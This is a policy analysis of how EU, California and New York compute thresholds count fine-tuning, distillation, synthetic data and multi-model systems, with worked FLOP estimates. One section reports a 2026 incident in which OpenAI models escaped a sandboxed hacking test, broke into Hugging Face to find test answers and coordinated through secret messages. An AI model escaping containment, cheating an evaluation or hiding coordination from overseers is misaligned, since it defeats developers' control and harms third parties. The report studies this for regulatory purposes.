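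Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog. For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor's own training therefore took about 3 times as much compute as the base model for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. Both ratios are far above the usual 2024 level of about one hundredth of the base model's compute, though two models from one company can't show an industry average. Neither figure separates reinforcement learning from the continued training on code.

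These shares allow a rough estimate of the total. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot trained K2.5 further, so its compute was higher. If the base accounts for 15 percent of Composer 2.5's compute, the total is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. This estimate depends on a rounded percentage, and Cursor may not have counted compute as the Commission does. But Cursor's additional training was so large that it almost certainly meets the one-third test. Even if 77 percent of that training compute had gone into generating attempts that did not count, the rest would be about 1.3 times the base's compute.

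The EU rules work reasonably well in this case. A modifier that adds this much training becomes the provider when it releases the model in the EU, and the base model's compute counts toward its total. If the EU had counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, it would have missed most of the compute. In California, 2 × 10^25 operations is far below the frontier-model threshold. Cursor also announced that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On the same estimate, that model would take at least 2 × 10^26 operations and exceed California's threshold as well.

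### Components tuned for different roles

A company that assembles a composite system often fine-tunes each model for its job. Suppose a startup downloads the four smaller example models, each from a different developer, and trains one to plan, one to search, one to read documents and one to write code. It uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP on each model, which is about 32 percent of the original compute, just under one third, and brings each model's total to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

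The startup has now used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for tuning, more than any of the original developers used to train a model. By the Commission's indicative test, it is still not the provider of any of the four models. If it had used the same amount on the orchestrator alone, the tuning would have equaled 127 percent of the orchestrator's original training compute and brought the total to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. The startup would then have become the orchestrator's provider and had to notify the Commission. The one-third test thus gives an advantage to companies that spread their training over several models, even those that do so only because specialized models suit their products.

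A company in California that trains all of its own models has even more room under the threshold. Each of the four larger example models could receive another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and finish at 9.84 × 10^25, just below it. The company would have used about 3.9 × 10^26 operations on the four models without training a frontier model. Before reinforcement learning used so much compute, developers would have had little use for this room.

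The company could also train the four models together, scoring their joint work on a task and using that score to update each model's parameters. The compute for those updates would count separately for each model. However, the orchestrator would learn partly from text the specialists generated during the attempts, and the Commission's rule on private training data could add the compute used to generate that text to the orchestrator's total. If the three specialists in the smaller set generated a combined 3 trillion tokens, this would add about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The specialists' original training would still not count toward the orchestrator's total.

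## How are distillation and synthetic data counted?

Unlike merging and fine-tuning, distillation passes on a model's abilities without reusing its parameters. A developer runs a trained model, called the teacher, and trains another, usually smaller, model, called the student, on its outputs. The teacher's training may have taken far more compute than the student's. The EU leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, but it counts the compute the teacher uses to produce private training data. Producing that data can take a trivial amount of compute or more than 10^25 FLOP by itself, depending on how the developer uses the teacher.

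### Two ways to learn from a teacher

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90 percent to "Canberra", 6 percent to "Sydney" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. In one kind of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities, which researchers call soft labels. A common method is to minimize this quantity at each position in the text:

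Loss = Σ p_v × log(p_v / q_v)

Here p_v is the teacher's probability for token v, q_v is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Ordinary text would show the student only that the next word was "Canberra", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a far more plausible mistake than "banana", so the student learns more from each token.

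In the other kind of distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it like any other text. This gives the student less information per token, but the developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. A company can distill a competitor's model through the competitor's online service, though the terms of service may forbid it.

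Text that a model generates for training is one form of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in producing and using it: training the model that generates the data, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Training on human writing uses compute only for the last.

### The EU's split rule

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, the student's own training counts in full and the teacher's training does not count. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training, but there are practical ones. A developer that distills another company's model may not know how much compute went into it, and one teacher can have hundreds of students. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed their compute. It would be very hard to decide how much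 of the compute from those 17 training runs to attribute to each model that later used the data.

The exclusion applies even when the teacher and the student are the same model, as when a company trains a model on its own best answers. Presumably, the company just doesn't count the original training a second time. If the exclusion went further, a company could exclude all of a model's pre-training compute by briefly training the model on its own outputs.

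The forward passes a teacher model runs to generate synthetic data count if the data is not publicly accessible, including those for samples the developer discards. The European Commission reasons that a developer who keeps the best 10 of 100 samples needed to generate all 100 to find them. Recital 111 of the AI Act also lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

A separate exemption makes this harder to apply. The Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation if they discard the results. So a company that keeps 10 of 100 samples must count all 100, but if the experiment fails and it discards them all, it counts none. Suppose a company generates ten datasets, tests a small model on each and uses the best. It could call the other nine failed experiments, while a regulator could call them discarded samples, which count.

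Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because, in the Commission's view, they may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. That reasoning makes sense for a company that collects text from the web and can't tell which pages came from a model. But the annex has no exception for a company that generated the data itself and then put it online, where the reasoning makes less sense.

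The law-firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines differently. It concludes that the original model's compute counts when a developer produces a smaller version by distillation or quantization, so the smaller version remains a general-purpose model. This is reasonable for quantization, which stores the same parameters less precisely. For distillation, it is hard to reconcile with the annex, because the test for general-purpose models uses the narrower meaning of training compute, and the teacher's training never updated the student's parameters.

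### A teacher and its student

Suppose the company uses one of the smaller example models, with 70 billion parameters, to teach a student with 8 billion. The teacher writes 10 trillion tokens and the company keeps the best tenth. It adds 14 trillion tokens of human text and trains the student on all 15 trillion. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6:

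Generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Student's training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

| Counting method | Student's total |
|---|---|
| EU rule, if the synthetic data is private | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| EU rule, if the synthetic data is public | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Student's training plus generation of the kept samples only | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Everything, including the teacher's 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

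All four totals are below 10^25, but the company could cut the EU figure by two thirds by publishing the synthetic data. If it published only the tokens it kept, a regulator might still ask about the 9 trillion it discarded. The company could answer with the Commission's argument that generating the discarded samples was part of producing the selected ones, which are now public.

The total also depends heavily on how much of the teacher's output the company keeps. If it kept the best 1 percent instead of the best 10 percent, the teacher would have to write 100 trillion tokens to yield the same trillion. Generation would then take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that the 8-billion-parameter student has high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues object to counting generation partly because the compute behind each training example varies with the filter. But better examples may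 produce a better student, in which case the extra compute did contribute to its capabilities.

Long texts raise the cost further. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a fuller formula for processing one token:

C_forward ≈ 2 × N + 2 × n_layers × d_attn × n_ctx

N is the number of parameters, n_layers is the number of layers, d_attn is the width of the attention output (attention is the part of the network that relates a token to earlier ones), and n_ctx is the length of the text so far. The second term is small for short texts. If the teacher has 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, and every sample is 100,000 tokens long, as some long chains of reasoning are, the second term adds about 47 percent on average. Generation then takes 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^24.

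### When the teacher supplies only probabilities

In soft-label distillation, the teacher model can output probabilities for existing text without generating any new text. The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the forward passes that "generate the data", but the guidelines do not specify whether probabilities count as data. A developer could argue that people wrote the text and the teacher only annotated it.

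The better reading is that these passes count. The Commission's general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the student learns from the probabilities they produce. The exemption for distillation covers only the compute used to *train* the teacher. The exemption for public data also fits poorly, because a table of a teacher's probabilities is not ordinary web text.

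This matters because the teacher has to process every token that it labels. If it labels everything the student trains on, the total is:

C_total ≈ (6 × P_student + 2 × P_teacher) × D

For the 70-billion-parameter teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's share is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times as much as the student's own training.

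Erben and colleagues would also count the teacher's passes here, but not those that generate ordinary synthetic text. Under their test, compute counts if it updates the student's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the student's current state. They compare generating synthetic text to building a dataset, because a company can store the text and use it to train other models. They also want to treat companies that generate data in-house the same as those that buy it. In the first example, they would count 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP whether or not the data was public. They acknowledge that Recital 111 suggests otherwise, so this part of their advice is difficult to follow in the EU.

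The study's treatment of soft labels does not fit its own test very well. A frozen teacher gives the same probabilities for a fixed text no matter what the student has learned, so the company could reuse them to train another student with the same vocabulary. The test works better when the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, because the text then depends on what the student can do at that point in training. An annex lists distillation among the unresolved problems.

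### California and New York

SB 53's definitions, in AGORA's copy, do not mention distillation. A student that starts from random parameters is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training almost certainly doesn't count. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate data counts. If the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies probabilities during training, its operations are arguably part of the "computing for the original training run". That argument is weaker if the company stored the teacher's outputs months earlier.

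The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, went further by defining two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from one of those, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so it covered both soft labels and generated text.

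At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24. The 8-billion-parameter student's own training would have cost only about $500,000, so the clause would not have covered it even if its teacher had been a frontier model. Including the cost of generating data would not have changed this, because the bill counted only the final training run. The clause also excluded a student of a student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind.

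The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the clause on distillation. It replaced the article that contained the clause with a new one, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The new article requires a yearly report from 2028 that can recommend changes to the law, so the state office that oversees developers could propose restoring the clause.

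### How much compute does distillation save?

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two ways to close what they saw as a loophole. Regulators could apply the full duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, much as New York's clause did but without a minimum cost. Or they could lower the thresholds for models that reuse earlier ones, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. These figures assume that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten.

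The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT, which is 40 percent smaller. But we can't infer from a student model's size how much compute it would have taken to train an equally good model without a teacher. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. That would justify an EU threshold of 4 × 10^24 rather than 10^24.

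Savings were larger for two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents teach a new one that may surpass them. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to train a new one quickly. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. These experiments date from 2018 and 2022 and did not involve large language models.

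The lower EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the example student if its data were private (2.1 × 10^24 FLOP) but not if the data were public (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP), so a developer could still avoid coverage by publishing the data. The other proposal would not cover the student in either case, because the student's teacher took only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Results from 2025 show that student models can keep much of a teacher's skill. That January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most drawn from its R1 reasoning model. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 7 billion solved 55.5 percent. The same 32-billion-parameter base solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

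If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, training the larger student on them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any of the thresholds. However, the students had already completed pre-training, so the experiment shows that distillation can add a skill to a capable model with little compute, not that it can replace pre-training. The smaller student also fell further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.1 percent against R1's 71.5. Erben and colleagues similarly report that small models trained on synthetic data have done well on particular mathematics tests but appear to lack the flexibility of larger models across subjects.

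Pistillo and Villalobos were also concerned that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only students below the threshold. In California, the developer would still have some duties. Training the teacher would make it a frontier developer, and if it were large enough, it would have to assess the catastrophic risks of using the teacher internally. It is less certain how EU law would apply. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company could argue that its teacher was one of these. The Commission might answer that the teacher was essential to a product on the EU market.

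### Four students of one teacher

Suppose the four 70-billion-parameter models in the smaller example set are students of a single teacher, which has 400 billion parameters and took 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP to train, like one model in the larger set. Each student still trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher and all four students takes 6.36 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the EU threshold.

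Each student has 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP left before it reaches the 10^25 threshold. The teacher uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it can generate about 4.6 trillion private tokens for each student within that limit.

| How the teacher helps | Teacher's passes | Total for each student | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 2 trillion private tokens for each student | 1.6 × 10^24 per student | 7.9 × 10^24 | None of the students |
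| Writes 5 trillion private tokens that all four share | 4 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | All four |
| Writes the same 5 trillion tokens, which the company publishes | 4 × 10^24, not counted | 6.3 × 10^24 | None of the students |
| Labels all 15 trillion tokens with probabilities | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.83 × 10^25, if the passes count | All four |

These results do not track how much the teacher contributes. Writing separate data for each of the four students takes 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and no student crosses the threshold. Writing one shared dataset takes less compute, but all four students cross the threshold, because the rule appears to count all the compute used to write shared data toward every model trained on it. With soft labels, the teacher's passes alone exceed 10^25 FLOP, so even a student with a billion parameters would cross the threshold.

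Distillation also makes more sense for a set of students than for one. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that a developer that needs only one student and must also train the teacher is generally better off training the small model directly. Distillation works better, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher already exists or will teach many students. A company building a composite system of several specialists is often in that position. However, students of one teacher may inherit the same mistakes, which would make them less useful for checking one another's work.

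New York's original distillation clause could have meant adding up the training costs of such students. Suppose a company distilled another developer's frontier model into four students and trained each with 3.84 × 10^25 operations. At about $27 million each, all four would have been frontier models if they had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, which the company could dispute for narrow specialists. The bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, and these four would have cost about $108 million. Smaller models normally added nothing to that total, but distilled ones could. Under the amended law, as in California, none of the four is a frontier model, so their costs do not matter.

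## How much capability lies below the thresholds?

The EU's systemic-risk presumption doesn't apply to the four smaller example models because they are separate models. This matters for safety only if the four can do together what one model trained with their combined 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP could do. A fair test would compare models from the same period, give the group and the single model the same tools and inference compute, and state every model's training compute. Published experiments usually don't meet the last condition because the companies with the strongest models keep their training compute secret.

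### Mixing answers from several models

The best-known early result is *Mixture-of-Agents* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the company Together AI. Six open models each answered the same request, then read all six answers and tried to write better ones. In the last step, one model combined the results into a final answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4. After a correction for answer length, the mixture won 65.1 percent of the comparisons. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, won 57.5 percent.

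All six models were probably below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it matches the models in the smaller example set. Databricks' DBRX took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Of the other four, an Alibaba model had the most active parameters, at 110 billion. It would have needed more than 15 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, which was a lot for an open model in early 2024. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI roughly estimates that it was above 10^25 FLOP.

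An assembly of models below the threshold beat GPT-4o, which was probably above it, but only on a test of which answers a judge prefers. That result is weak evidence about whether the assembly could plan a cyberattack or solve a hard research problem. The comparison was also uneven, since the assembly used at least 13 model calls for each request and GPT-4o used one.

It is also doubtful that the variety of models caused the gain. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues at Princeton replaced the six models with six samples from the model that did best on this test by itself. The win rate rose to 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for a mixture of the same depth. Across three other tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, sampling the best model also beat mixing by 3.8 percent on average. Mixing did worse because weaker models' answers lower the quality of the final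 model's input, which usually outweighs the benefit of added variety.

Li and colleagues then ran a test that should have favored mixing. They combined a general model, a mathematics model and a coding model, and tested them on a blend of all three subjects. Mixing won, but by less than half a percentage point. The experiment was small and pooled the models' answers, so it doesn't rule out larger gains when specialists divide up a long task. Still, it suggests that much of what looks like cooperation between models comes from giving the system more attempts.

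### Teams that divide up the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team that split a task among their members. It tested 180 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams and the single agents had the same tools and about the same total number of tokens, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

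The results depended on the task. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.9 percent higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs and a third looks at the market. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The agents had to divide a fixed number of tokens, so each had fewer for reasoning, and they used some of those on messages to one another.

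Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once it could solve about 45 percent of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to bring small gains or losses. Teams also amplified errors, by the study's measure 17.2 times when agents worked without checking one another and 4.4 times under a coordinator.

The study controlled inference compute well, but it can't show what a set of sub-threshold models could do, because the three companies have not published the models' training compute and each team consisted of copies of one powerful model rather than several weaker ones. The study does show which tasks deserve attention. The four example models would have the best chance of matching a larger model on work that divides into separate parts, such as searching many documents or testing many pieces of software for flaws.

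A trained orchestrator might do better. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford-led team, describes AgentFlow, a system with four roles: a planner, an executor that uses tools, a verifier and a writer. The same open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters, fills all four. The researchers trained only the planner, using reinforcement learning while the whole system was running. This raised the average score by about 17 percentage points. Using GPT-4o as the planner, without this training, raised it by only about 6 points.

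AgentFlow beat GPT-4o by 8 points on search tasks and by 14 to 18 points in mathematics, science and general assistance. Its component model, Qwen2.5, was trained on a reported 18 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. But GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time of the comparison and answered without AgentFlow's tools, so the results mix the effects of combining models, adding tools and using newer training methods.

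NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (2025) compared its system with a stronger model, GPT-5. Its orchestrator, with 8 billion parameters, scored 37.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while GPT-5 with tools scored 35.1 percent. However, the orchestrator could ask GPT-5 for help, so the result is good evidence that a small model can manage a large one cheaply, but poor evidence about systems in which every model is small.

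These experiments leave the main question open. The ensembles in *Pre-training under infinite compute* come closest to a clean comparison because one group trained all the models, but those models learned from only 200 million tokens. Nobody has published a test in which several separately trained models, each known to have used less than 10^25 FLOP, match a current model known to have used more.

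### Trading training compute for inference compute

If extra attempts explain much of the gain, it is more useful to compare training compute with inference compute. A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more inference compute, either to let it reason for longer or to sample many answers and choose one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for about 100 times more training compute, and that the rate differs between mathematics and code.

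Suppose the exchange is steady across that range. Then a model needs k times its usual inference compute to match one trained with m times as much compute:

k = m^r

Here r is the exchange rate, between 1 and 1.5 on Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate. For one of the smaller example models, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

| Training compute of the model to match | Ratio to the example model (m) | Inference multiplier if r = 1 | Inference multiplier if r = 1.5 |
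|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2.52 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10^26 | 16 | 16 | 63 |
| 6.3 × 10^26 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The second row matters most for composite systems. If these rates held, a single example model could match the 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP model with 4 to 8 times as much inference compute, and the company would not need the other three models. A rule that added up the training compute of all four would also fail to cover this, because running one model eight times adds no training compute.

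An experiment with known training compute gives a similar rate. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent let copies of a model vote on the answers to school mathematics problems. They used two of Meta's Llama 2 models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, which had both trained on 2 trillion tokens. The larger model therefore took 5.4 times as much training compute. When 15 copies of the smaller model voted, they roughly matched a single answer from the larger one. That makes r about 1.6, slightly worse than the top of Pistillo and Villalobos's range. (Both models took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the rate may not carry over to larger ones.)

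Voting works for school mathematics because each answer is a number, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In programming, a developer can often do better by running automated tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with an open coding model from DeepSeek. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs on its first attempt. With 250 attempts at each bug, it fixed 56 percent at least once. The best single-attempt system, built on stronger models, fixed 43 percent. The DeepSeek model had 21 billion active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

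However, someone has to recognize the one good attempt among the 250. The benchmark has tests that do this, but a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check and relied on voting or a reward model to pick an answer, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

Repeated attempts also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

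1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 45 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of solving it at least once, but if it has no chance on any attempt, more attempts don't help. Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google measured this limit in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). With the same total compute, a small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times larger on easy and medium mathematics problems, but extra training helped more on the hardest problems. This makes it harder to predict danger from the exchange rate, because the capabilities that worry regulators most may be near the edge of what a model can do.

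Cost sets another limit, and it depends on how much people use the model. The single model with 140 billion parameters takes 1.89 × 10^25 FLOP more to train than one example model, and uses 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the example model has to generate eight answers for every one that the user sees, it uses 8 × 1.4 × 10^11 = 1.12 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The savings on training then run out after about 22 trillion tokens of final answers:

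(1.89 × 10^25) / (1.12 × 10^12 − 2.8 × 10^11) ≈ 2.25 × 10^13

A company with a popular chatbot might pass that point, in which case it would do better to train the larger model. A small group that wanted a few thousand very good answers, for example to find flaws in a particular piece of software, would never come near it. Heavy inference therefore suits narrow, valuable tasks, including some that attackers want to do.

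Composite systems can use inference more efficiently than simple repetition does. A verifier can reject bad attempts early, and specialists may succeed on steps where the orchestrator has almost no chance. So the four example models might do better than the table suggests on some tasks, though the experiments so far have not reliably measured how much better.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The question of combinations became less central on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as Vladimir Nesov quotes him in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*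 (2026).

The forum user backslashN reports that, according to a follow-up post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first large run, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving those out. That makes the figure broadly comparable with SB 53's count, which also includes later training. It is less clear how Anthropic treated the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train any larger teacher model. Those choices can change a total by a factor of several, as the EU's rules on distillation show.

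McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders have to estimate them. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that several versions of Opus, the next model down, took less. Nesov had previously put the initial training of one Opus generation at about 3 × 10^26, so the disclosure suggests that even someone who follows the subject closely overestimated by at least a factor of three. Estimating is difficult partly because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. A chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and Nesov's earlier estimate assumed 8-bit training. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so two runs that keep the same chips busy for the same time can have very different legal totals.

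McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, IT之家 reports. He expects this to continue, and perhaps speed up, as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. Compute would still matter, since better algorithms also make large runs more productive, but a fixed threshold would correspond to a higher level of capability each year. Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. On that guess, if one of Anthropic's top models had originally needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using the new methods could train an equally good one with about 10^26 FLOP.

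Anthropic's statement is favorable to itself, and outsiders can't check it. But the company has some reason not to publish it, since the figures help competitors. What it told regulators could also bring it more duties, because it has been asking since June for a lower threshold in the United States, and McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. This makes the claim more credible. McCandlish's view that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals is only a belief, though, because they keep their figures secret too.

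When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing could push more and more models over the threshold and bring in developers the legislature had not meant to cover. A year later, some of the most capable models were instead below the threshold.

The legal effect depends on what else a company has trained. If training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer. It still would not need a transparency report for an Opus model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model led every benchmark at release. A rival that trained only models of that size would have no duties under SB 53.

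Such a model would be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk presumption would apply. But the EU threshold has had the same weakness at a lower level. DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, on a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Judging by the company's figures for chip time, the later training added only a few hundredths of the EU threshold. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models at the time, scored 79.2. So R1 was close to the frontier in at least one subject with about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

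Each of these cases involves a single model from one developer, with no orchestrator, so even a perfect rule for composite systems would not cover it. These models also make composite systems harder to regulate, since a company could now build one from models that are each close to the frontier but still below California's threshold.

backslashN worries about a wider consequence. Some proposals for international agreements would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous model with the chips left over. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored groups of chips are more useful. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the *dangerous* capabilities require, and the most capable models may still need more than 10^26.

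### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. The incident is well documented, but other accounts give a different reason why no law required a report.

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking ability, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to outside software,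 used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

This was a composite system in practice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, though KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three models in all. The agents also organized themselves to some extent. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents left secret messages for one another, about 1,200 found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. A training-compute threshold would apply to the two or three underlying models, regardless of how many copies ran or how they worked together.

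OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether this was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by two legal researchers (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), goes through the law's four categories. Three require actual injury, death or very large damage, which rules them out here. The fourth covers a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

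Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, since the break-in hurt nobody and cost little. They are less sure about the exception for tests, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Neither KQED nor Arnold and Llerena attribute the gap to training compute.

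State officials used the word "threshold", which may have caused some confusion. At an August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which Mission Local connects to the law's list of incidents. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Her remark could refer to compute, but the article again links it to incident reports.

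California has since reviewed its rules, and on November 18 it published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. It does not mention any that the law missed because of a compute threshold.

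McCandlish could still be right. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its deception category both apply only when a frontier model is involved. If every model in the attack took less than 10^26 operations to train, the law would not cover the incident, regardless of any injuries or deception. OpenAI has not published how much compute the models took to train, so the claim remains unconfirmed. But the law's definition of an incident is enough to explain why the state received no mandatory report, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that definition.

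The missing figures also make it hard to check a claim about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. But in 2026 that bill's main duties would also have depended on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, as McCandlish's remark implies, those duties would not have applied to them either.

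## Could a compute rule add up the components?

Most of today's thresholds apply to one model at a time, but a legislature could write a broader rule. It could add up the training compute of every model in a system, include the compute used to run the models, count everything one developer trains, or lower the threshold until it covers the individual models. Each of these changes would cover some versions of the four-model product, but would also miss other versions or cover products that nobody is worried about.

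### Adding up every model in a system

The simplest rule adds together the training compute of each model in a system:

C_system = C_1 + C_2 + ... + C_n

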